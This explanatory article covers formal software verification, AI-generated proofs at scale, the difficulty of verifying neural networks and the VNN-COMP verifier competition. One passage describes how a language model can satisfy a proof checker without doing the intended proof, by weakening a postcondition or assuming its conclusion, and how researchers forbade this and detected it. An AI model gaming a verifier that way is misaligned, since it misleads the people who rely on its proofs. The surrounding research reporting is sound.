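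New versions of seL4 need new proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends its proofs, completed the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. In June it had finished proving functional correctness for a version that supports software of different criticality on one machine, which is important for cars. That proof took years and so far covers only RISC-V, an open processor design.

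The fourth project concerned physical motion more than code. ACAS X is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and the version for large airliners looks up its advice to pilots, such as "climb" or "descend", in a huge precomputed table. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues used KeYmaera to work out when each kind of advice is safe. "Safe" meant that the two aircraft would never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The theorem assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot follows the advice promptly and firmly enough. When the researchers compared their results with a development version of the table, they found cases where its advice conflicted with the theorem. (Neural networks that replace the table need other methods.)

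### How AI changed the cost

Kleppmann argued that such projects were rare because, for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than proving there were none. He expected AI to change this, partly because proofs suit language models unusually well. If a model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

In late 2025, Yang and colleagues measured the change on 849 proof tasks from real systems, including operating systems and storage software. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o could prove at most 20% of the tasks in three such projects. In the new study, the best combination of model and tools proved over 80%, taking an average of 7.2 minutes per task. It also proved 33 tasks in Atmosphere that human experts had not yet finished.

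A model can satisfy the verifier without completing the intended proof, either by weakening a postcondition or by assuming what it is supposed to prove. The researchers prohibited both and gave the models a separate program that detects such changes.

Less than a year later, AI was proving properties of whole libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 widely used open-source libraries. The project started with fuzz tests, which feed a program many semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude tried instead to prove that no input could cause a crash.

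EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. The proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check programmers write into their code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzz test could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The proofs use a model of a RISC-V processor running one self-contained, single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux.

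Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the typical proof at 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

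The work took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, but seL4's theorem is much stronger. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would satisfy the no-crash property without being functionally correct. In at least one case, Claude proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to a published standard.

Other groups have produced proofs of similar scale for other processors. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, down to the instructions of a 64-bit Arm processor. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million".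 *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

Proving theorems directly about machine code removes the need to trust the compiler. It also avoids the risk that a hand-made model differs from the real program. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used AI agents to copy parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. To catch copying errors, the agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. By November 2026, the project had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

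### Bugs at the unverified edges

The best evidence of how well proofs hold up comes from people who try to break verified software. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 325 bugs that they had found by feeding random programs to C compilers. They found a few in CompCert, a C compiler with a verified core, in parts that the proof did not then cover, but they found no wrong translation in the core after about six years of processor time. One problem came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert produced code that the real processor couldn't run, although the proof was valid for the processor as described.

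Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2017 for three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols.

Recent projects have had the same trouble. A programmer who fuzzed a verified version of zlib found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) discusses a bug in a virtual machine. An earlier verification project had established strong properties for only certain parts of the machine. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different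 things.

The proofs for the October 2026 libraries don't cover anything that the RISC-V model leaves out. OpenNET mentions multithreading, code loaded at run time, and hardware faults as examples. Most phones and servers don't use RISC-V processors, and changing the compiler or processor changes the machine code, so the theorems don't automatically apply to the copies of these libraries that people run. Those copies can still benefit from the bug fixes if the maintainers adopt them.

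### Who checks the specification?

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Checking the specification was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line, and a program confirmed that Claude's version matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. For software, there is much more to read. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. In the tasks that Yang and colleagues collected, the specification averaged 496 lines and the proof only 50.

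Developers manage this in different ways. Google DeepMind had an agent write Signal's specifications under human guidance, and did not let the agents writing the proofs change them. Andrews and Zhang had a second AI agent review each piece of work, which takes less human effort, though two similar models may misinterpret something in the same way. Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from existing fuzz tests. This approach scaled largely because "does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every program.

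Few rules for autonomous vehicles are so generic. No existing fuzz test defines what a car should do at a closed lane, so people who understand traffic have to write and check that rule. AI greatly reduces the work of proving that the software follows the rule, provided the software consists of instructions that a person could, in principle, have written.

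## Why are learned components harder to guarantee?

A neural network is software too, and the instructions that run it are simple. They multiply the inputs by numbers called weights, add up the results, apply a simple function to each sum, and repeat this for each layer. Engineers can verify these instructions in the usual way. But what the network does depends on the weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs match a collection of examples.

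Researchers have mostly applied formal methods to the parts of autonomous systems that are not learned. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found only 31 that applied formal methods to a learned component. The difficulty of guaranteeing learned components has several causes, and some will be much easier to remove than others.

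### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The braking proof started from an inequality about position and speed. A proof that a pedestrian detector is correct would have to start from an exact statement of which images contain a pedestrian. A computer represents a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, and the same person produces a different list with each change of pose, coat or lighting. Nobody has found a formula that separates the lists that show a pedestrian from those that don't. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats.

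A requirement such as "brake if a pedestrian is within stopping distance" is easy to state, but it describes real objects, while a network computes with features. Safety experts discussed this "semantic gap" at a 2024 seminar, as Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. *Vehicle* (2024), which presents a language for writing specifications, calls a closely related problem the embedding gap. Engineers can apply a theorem about a network's input numbers to the world only if they know how those numbers relate to real objects. That relation is just a change of units for an aircraft's speed, but for a camera image it involves the lens, the weather and everything in view.

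### Weights have no readable parts

Engineers verify large programs piece by piece, because each function has a job that someone can state. Bollig gives two tiny networks that show what happens without such pieces. Both take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and pass them through three units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. The first network computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

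The last two terms always combine to x₂. The first term adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if it does, so the output is always the larger of the two inputs. The second network has the same layout but different weights:

0.24 ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

The learned network turns 3 and 2 into 3.049, 4 and 9 into 9.026, and 4 and 93 into 92.79, but it turns 100 and 0 into 107.9, and −5 and −3 into 0.07. A tester who tried only the first three pairs might wrongly conclude that it always outputs the larger number, with a small error. Its third unit compares the inputs, but it is hard to say what the first unit is for, so a proof has to deal with all three units together.

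Vision networks can have millions of weights. *BlockCert* (2025) notes that verification tools typically treat a network as a single object, and it tries to certify language models one block at a time instead. The experts at the 2024 seminar saw a deeper problem in the lack of a well-tested theory of how learned models fail. Engineers have such theories for conventional hardware and software, and use them to decide what to check.

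### The cases multiply

Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off. Once a verifier has assumed a setting for every unit, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) explains that n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of settings. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on networks with seven layers of 200 units, which classify handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Even these networks have up to 2¹⁴⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 422 digits.

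Verifiers can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, although a theorem shows that the problem is hard in general. Model checkers for ordinary programs also face a rapidly growing number of combinations, but programmers can often avoid checking them all by verifying each function separately. This is much harder for a network because it lacks readable parts.

### Behaviour depends on the training data

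Training gives no assurance about inputs that differ from the examples, whereas the two-car theorem covers even braking patterns that no driver has tried. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) mentions a Tesla on autopilot that crashed into a trailer because the system failed to recognise the white trailer against a bright sky. According to the paper, the test data had not included such a case.

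Ideally, a guarantee would cover every image the car's camera will capture on the road. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Engineers therefore tend to specify behaviour in small regions around the training images. An image of a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume probably lies outside all these regions, so a proof about the regions would not apply to it.

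*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) shows how data can stand in for requirements. The project used images from flight simulators to build a system that recognises airport signs. One requirement was that the data include snowy weather, and 48 of the 552 images in the project's traceability table were tagged "snow". A reviewer can confirm that those 48 images show snow, but not that they represent all the snowy conditions an aircraft will encounter.

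### Adversarial examples

Networks can also fail on images that look almost identical to ones they classify correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change the network's output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to these examples in a 2014 paper, which, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, showed that even the most accurate networks had this weakness.

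Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a detector's output. Suppose a stop-sign detector adds up 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and reports a sign if the total is positive. An attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by about 0.00004, and together they lower it by 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.015. Testing with random noise would therefore probably never reveal the problem, even though an attacker who knew the weights could find it in one calculation. Real networks are more complicated, but a ReLU network also computes a weighted sum as long as the changes to the input don't switch any unit on or off.

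Similar failures can occur without an attacker. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with a program that searches for inputs on which similar networks disagree. One steering network turned left at a bend, but when the researchers darkened the image slightly, it turned right, into the guardrail. The program found thousands of errors, each in less than a second on average.

These results changed what engineers could conclude from test accuracy, the share of images held back from training that a network classifies correctly. A network with 99% accuracy on 10,000 test images could have an adversarial example very close to each of the 9,900 images it classifies correctly, and the test would miss them because such examples almost never turn up by chance. Test accuracy can therefore be a good estimate of how often a network fails on similar data, but it can't rule out failures on images very close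 to the ones tested. Adding adversarial examples to the training data helps, but Cordeiro and colleagues still described the problem as unresolved in 2025.

### Retraining voids earlier proofs

When programmers fix a bug, they usually change a few lines, and most of the old proof still applies. Retraining a neural network, however, can change weights in every layer. Ugare and colleagues note that complete verifiers at the time had to start from scratch after even a slight change. Their tool reuses the record of which cases the verifier had to split when it checked the original network. This made verification 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers, and 3.8 times faster for networks based on ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X.

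*Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) lists another approach, differential verification, which proves a limit on how much two networks' outputs can differ. If the old network always braked at least 0.5 metres per second squared harder than necessary, and the new network's output differs by at most 0.3, then the new network still brakes hard enough. But developers often retrain a network to change its behaviour, and the difference may then be too large for this argument to work.

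Updating a learned component can also change its behaviour on subjects the update wasn't meant to affect. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two language models received four updates in a row, three on medicine, law and policy and one to edit facts. Afterwards, behaviour outside the intended subjects had drifted by 19.0% in one model and 41.1% in the other. An "anchored" training method reduced the drift to 4.3% and 5.8%.

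*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is that it loses its certification, because test reports and outside reviews all refer to the old weights. Keeping the old weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because the operating environment can change until the developers' assumptions no longer hold (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026).

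### A braking rule and a stop-sign network compared

| | Hand-written braking rule | Stop-sign network |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers specify | The vehicle never passes point m | Labelled images and a target accuracy |
| What they can trace to a requirement | Every term, such as b to the brake tests and ε to the controller's timing | The training data and the overall design, but no individual weight |
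| What full code coverage means | The tests have tried both braking and accelerating | Very little, since one image can run every line |
| What survives an update | The theorem, which holds for every positive b | Nothing automatically, unless someone bounds the change |

If worn brakes reduce b from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the rule's required distance at 20 metres per second rises from 54.35 to 65.4 metres. Engineers only have to change the value of b, because the same proof still applies.

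Aviation formally requires traceability. The industry's main software standard, DO-178C, asks developers to link requirements, code and tests in both directions so that reviewers can see why each piece of code is there. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) concluded in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that this is practically impossible for a neural network's weights. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation report that described the link between requirements and a trained network as "statistical rather than deterministic".

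Code coverage is also less informative for neural networks. In a conventional program, it reveals branches that no test has reached, which might contain a bug or an unwanted function. A network's code has hardly any branches. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of their networks, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units. They proposed measuring the share of units that a set of tests activates, and other researchers have since suggested many refinements. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes several, including four adaptations of the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C.

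It is unclear how useful these substitutes are. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a leading one breaks two basic rules for such measures: adding tests should never lower the score, and the order of the tests should not matter. Even a measure that followed both rules would show only that the tests had exercised the network widely, since nobody knows which units implement which requirement.

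Engineers can work around some of these difficulties. For the runway-sign system, Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 certification objectives for software of medium criticality. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the trained networks instead of the final code. They justified the other five, including objectives on traceability and coverage, by running two different networks side by side and suppressing the output when the networks disagreed.

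### Would a full specification make the network unnecessary?

Bollig remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. This suggests a general argument that learned components can't be proved fully correct. A full specification gives the right output for every input. Anyone who had one could turn it into an ordinary program, so people use networks only where they have no full specification, and without one they can't prove full correctness.

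The argument is convincing for recognising pedestrians, but less so for tasks where a specification is much easier to check than to satisfy. "Reach the parking space without touching anything" is a clear requirement, and a short program can check a proposed path against a map. Finding a path may take a long search, so a network that quickly suggests good ones would still be useful. For ACAS Xu, engineers already had a table of the advice they wanted the system to give, and they trained networks to imitate it because the table took up too much memory.

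A guarantee can also use a partial specification, which rules out particular mistakes without defining the right output for every input. The simplest kind is a limit on the output, such as a maximum steering angle. Engineers can enforce this limit with a line of ordinary code after the network, without proving anything about the network's weights. But the car could still hit a wall while steering within the limit.

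A monotonic output changes in only one direction as an input grows. For a learned brake controller f, engineers might require that at the same speed v, a shorter distance d to the obstacle never leads to weaker braking:

if d₁ ≤ d₂, then f(d₁, v) ≥ f(d₂, v)

This property would rule out a sudden release of the brakes as the car gets closer, but a controller that always braked too gently would still satisfy it. Checking the property means comparing two runs of the same network. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for such properties, supported such comparisons only through workarounds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) added direct support.

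The designers of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. One, described by Cordeiro and colleagues, is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruding aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this property and still advise a turn towards the intruder, so engineers need another property to forbid that. They can write it the same way, as ranges for the inputs and a restriction on the advice, because the five inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed.

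Stability under small changes is useful even when the inputs are pixels. Cordeiro and colleagues define it around a given input x̂ as

for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

In other words, if the input changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most δ. The formula compares the network's outputs with each other, so it doesn't require a definition of a stop sign. For the same reason, it can't show that the labels are correct. A network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly stable, and if a network misreads the original image, a proof of stability shows only that it makes the same mistake on all the neighbouring ones.

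Engineers can sometimes derive a requirement for perception from physics. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash, so the detector must never miss the vehicle 14 times in a row. Testers can check this on video where people have marked the vehicle, but proving it for all possible video would again require defining a vehicle in pixels. Some researchers instead assume a limit on perception errors and prove the rest of the system safe, as in the "perception contracts" of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026).

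### What cheaper computing and AI-written proofs can change

Cheaper computing makes it practical to check more cases, but if a verifier has to try them all, doubling the computing power lets it handle only one more unit. Reusing work from earlier checks has also brought modest gains so far. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times across related questions about one network. Das and colleagues improved on an earlier reuse technique by a factor of 1.13 on average, and found that reuse is unlikely to save any time for some networks.

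The benefit for retraining could be larger. If a verifier can check a property overnight, developers can recheck it after every update. If computing gets ten times cheaper, they can check ten times as many properties. People would still have to repeat any reviews that depend on human judgement.

AI-written proofs are most promising for the conventional software around a network's weights. Roy and colleagues note that verifiers often treat a network's numbers as exact, while the computer that runs it rounds them. They also note that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, has no formal definition of what its operations mean. AI could probably help fix both problems. It might also find useful intermediate statements about groups of units, which a proof checker could then confirm. That would partly make up for networks' lack of readable parts, although some networks may have no statements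 simple enough to help.

Neither development lets engineers predict what a car will encounter. A faster verifier can check more variations of the images they have, but it can't help them anticipate a new kind of vehicle that nobody has photographed. To handle such cases, they need new data or a way to detect unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving.

The missing specification is the hardest cause to remove. Developers could use a much stronger AI model to label every image and treat those labels as the specification. A verifier might then prove that the car's network always gives the same labels as the stronger model, which would be useful if that model were very reliable. But the stronger model is also a learned component, and proving that it labels every pedestrian correctly would require the same missing definition.

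## How is a property of a neural network proved?

To verify a neural network f is to show that, for a chosen region X of inputs and a condition P on the output,

for every x in X, P(f(x)) holds

The property to be proved is that for every input in a set X, the network's output satisfies a condition P. Examples are the rule that the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, and the requirement that small changes to a photograph leave its label the same. A verifier is a program that searches X for an input that violates P. It ends with a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer.

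### Two cases for every unit

A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of earlier values. Each half of its graph is a straight line, which linear programming, a standard technique for linear equations and inequalities, can handle quickly, but the bend at zero is difficult. A verifier can remove the bend by solving the problem once with the unit on (z ≥ 0) and once with it off (z ≤ 0), but doing this for all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network gives up to 2³⁰⁰ problems, or about 10⁹⁰.

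Many units don't need two cases. If z stays between 0.3 and 0.8 for every input in X, for example, the unit is always on. Only units that can be on or off depending on the input, which researchers call unstable, need both.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This puts it among a large group of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to choose "true" or "false" for each of several variables so as to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes for each clause

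1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

where the q's are the clause's three parts, and "not c" enters as 1 − c. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if all three are false. The network adds up these results, and for n clauses the total reaches n only if every clause is satisfied. Extra units can exclude inputs between 0 and 1, for example by requiring ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) to equal ½. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

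This result concerns the worst case, and the networks that engineers train may be much easier to verify. But any complete verifier will probably need exponential time on some networks. Mistaken claims of proof are also harder to catch than mistaken counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas a proof that none exists may be enormous.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

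Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The task is to prove that y ≤ 2.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is too loose because the method doesn't account for both units depending on x₂. The first reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₂ = −1.

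Linear relaxation keeps track of such connections. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which improves the bound, but 3 is still too high. Splitting both units finishes the job:

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest value |
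|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, and the property holds. The bound is exact, since every input with x₁ = 1 gives y = 2. All three methods are sound, but only splitting is complete. If the task had been to prove y ≤ 1.5, the first two methods would have failed and left it unclear whether the property was false or the bound was too loose. Splitting would have produced a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

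### How practical verifiers work

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. The paper's example is a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the task is to determine whether an x between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the network's output to 0.5, which forces the first unit to output 0.5 while its input is still zero. It repairs the mismatch by raising that input to 0.5, then adjusts x and the second unit to fit, and finds the solution x = 0.5 without splitting any units. It splits a unit only after five repairs.

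Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable during the search. For the small network above, it would look for an input with y ≥ 2.5. Neither unit can output more than 2, so each would have to contribute at least 0.5, and both would have to be on. But then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. This contradiction proves the property without any splits. In a test, Reluplex solved all eight simple problems about ACAS Xu networks, the slowest in 93 seconds. Four general-purpose logic solvers solved at most two each within four hours, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three.

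Bound propagation, as in the CROWN family, applies linear relaxation to deep networks. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, replacing each unstable unit with a line above or below its graph, until only a linear formula in the inputs remains. The line below can have any slope from 0 to 1. In the small network, a slope of 0 for both units gives the lower bound y ≥ 0, while a slope of 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. The α-CROWN method searches for the best slopes, and β-CROWN uses the assumptions that splits introduce. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors handle well.

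Other tools push a whole set of values forward through the network. A zonotope is a set described by a centre plus several terms that each vary between −1 and 1, and different quantities can share terms. For the small network, the output becomes

y = 1 + e₁ + e₃/2 + e₄/2

where e₁ is x₁, and e₃ and e₄ stand for the errors from relaxing the two units. This gives a range from −1 to 3, although y is never negative. A star set adds linear inequalities that the terms must obey, so it can record that a ReLU's output is at least zero. It gives a range from 0 to 3 without splitting and the exact range from 0 to 2 with it. The price is a linear program for each bound. NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, tries a rough approximation, then a tighter one, and computes the exact set only if both fail.

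Most leading tools now use branch and bound, which combines quickly computed bounds with splitting. The verifier bounds the whole region and, if the bound is too loose, splits the problem and bounds each part. Suppose it splits on the first unit of the small network. With that unit off, relaxing the second gives y ≤ 2, so this half needs no further splitting. With the first unit on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier must split the second unit too. It checks three cases instead of four, and in a large network it can avoid an enormous number of cases.

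*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reduces the work further by cutting away parts of the region where a linear bound already proves the property. For example, the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 proves it wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. In the remaining strip, both units' inputs lie between −0.5 and 2, so the tighter bound ReLU(z) ≤ 0.8(z + 0.5) holds. This gives y ≤ 0.8(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof without any split. The technique is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Its developers say that it cut running time by more than half on one set of problems about the stability of learned controllers.

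### The ACAS Xu networks

The 45 ACAS Xu networks take up less than three megabytes, compared with more than two gigabytes for the table they approximate. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six layers of 50 units. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

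Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties across the continuous range of inputs between such samples.

| Situation | Required advice | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear" below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. Same as 1 | "Clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
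| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching | Never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
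| 9. Nearby intruder, previously "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Distant intruder | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took four and a half days of computing in total and about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the narrowed ranges often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

The two properties were refuted for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed on that input with the table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already suggested the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the fault was in the specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear" can score worst after a turn advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The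 researchers decided that this was acceptable.

Property 3 covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds, two aircraft at the same height would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of three degrees per second to help much. The proof rules out an absurd piece of advice, but engineers would need to prove other properties to show that the network gives good advice earlier.

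Verification has since become much faster. In the 2025 competition, which checked the first four properties on all 45 networks, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is now a worked example of this benchmark for users of a commercial toolbox.

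### The annual competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools, which ran on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 16 benchmarks, each a set of related questions with a time limit, and a second track had nine more. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, got nothing for a timeout and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores so that every benchmark counted equally.

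The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the roughly 2,700 questions in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. The questions it left open all concerned image recognition. NeuralSAT, which adapts techniques from logic solvers, came second with 2,437, and the zonotope-based PyRAT came third with 2,092. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch and bound.

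Counting wrong answers was difficult because computers round numbers. The result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, which varies between processors, so a counterexample that breaks the specification by a ten-millionth on one machine may satisfy it on another. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier years, so they published two sets of results. They counted 62 wrong answers when they required counterexamples to break the specification exactly on their own machine. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth made more counterexamples valid, which contradicted more claims of proof and raised the count to 495. Only α,β-CROWN and nnenum, a star-set tool, had no wrong answers under either rule.

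One tool, SobolBox, accounted for 437 of the 495. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme ones and answers "proved" if it finds no violation, a method its developer openly describes as unsound. The penalty doesn't fully discourage this, because guessing "proved" raises a tool's expected score whenever the guess has a better than 94% chance of being right.

The strict rule also allowed some doubtful claims. On a benchmark of 200 questions about small photographs, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 questions received both verdicts. NNV still took first place on that benchmark under the strict rule, but with the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of its proofs as wrong and its score fell to zero. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

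The organisers changed the rule for 2026 because a tolerance can turn a true property into a false one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the input of a counterexample must now lie exactly inside the region, and that the organisers replay it on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise tools that claimed a proof. Under this rule, which the organisers call a compromise, two tools can earn points for opposite answers to the same question.

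The 2026 competition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon on July 24, was also larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track, plus 245 in the second track, which included new sets on adaptive cruise control and on monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third. AI can evidently write a competitive verifier quickly, but a verifier is a large program, and a high score doesn't prove that it is sound.

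### How large are the networks?

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. It isn't the hardest to verify, though, as α,β-CROWN's 2025 results show.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
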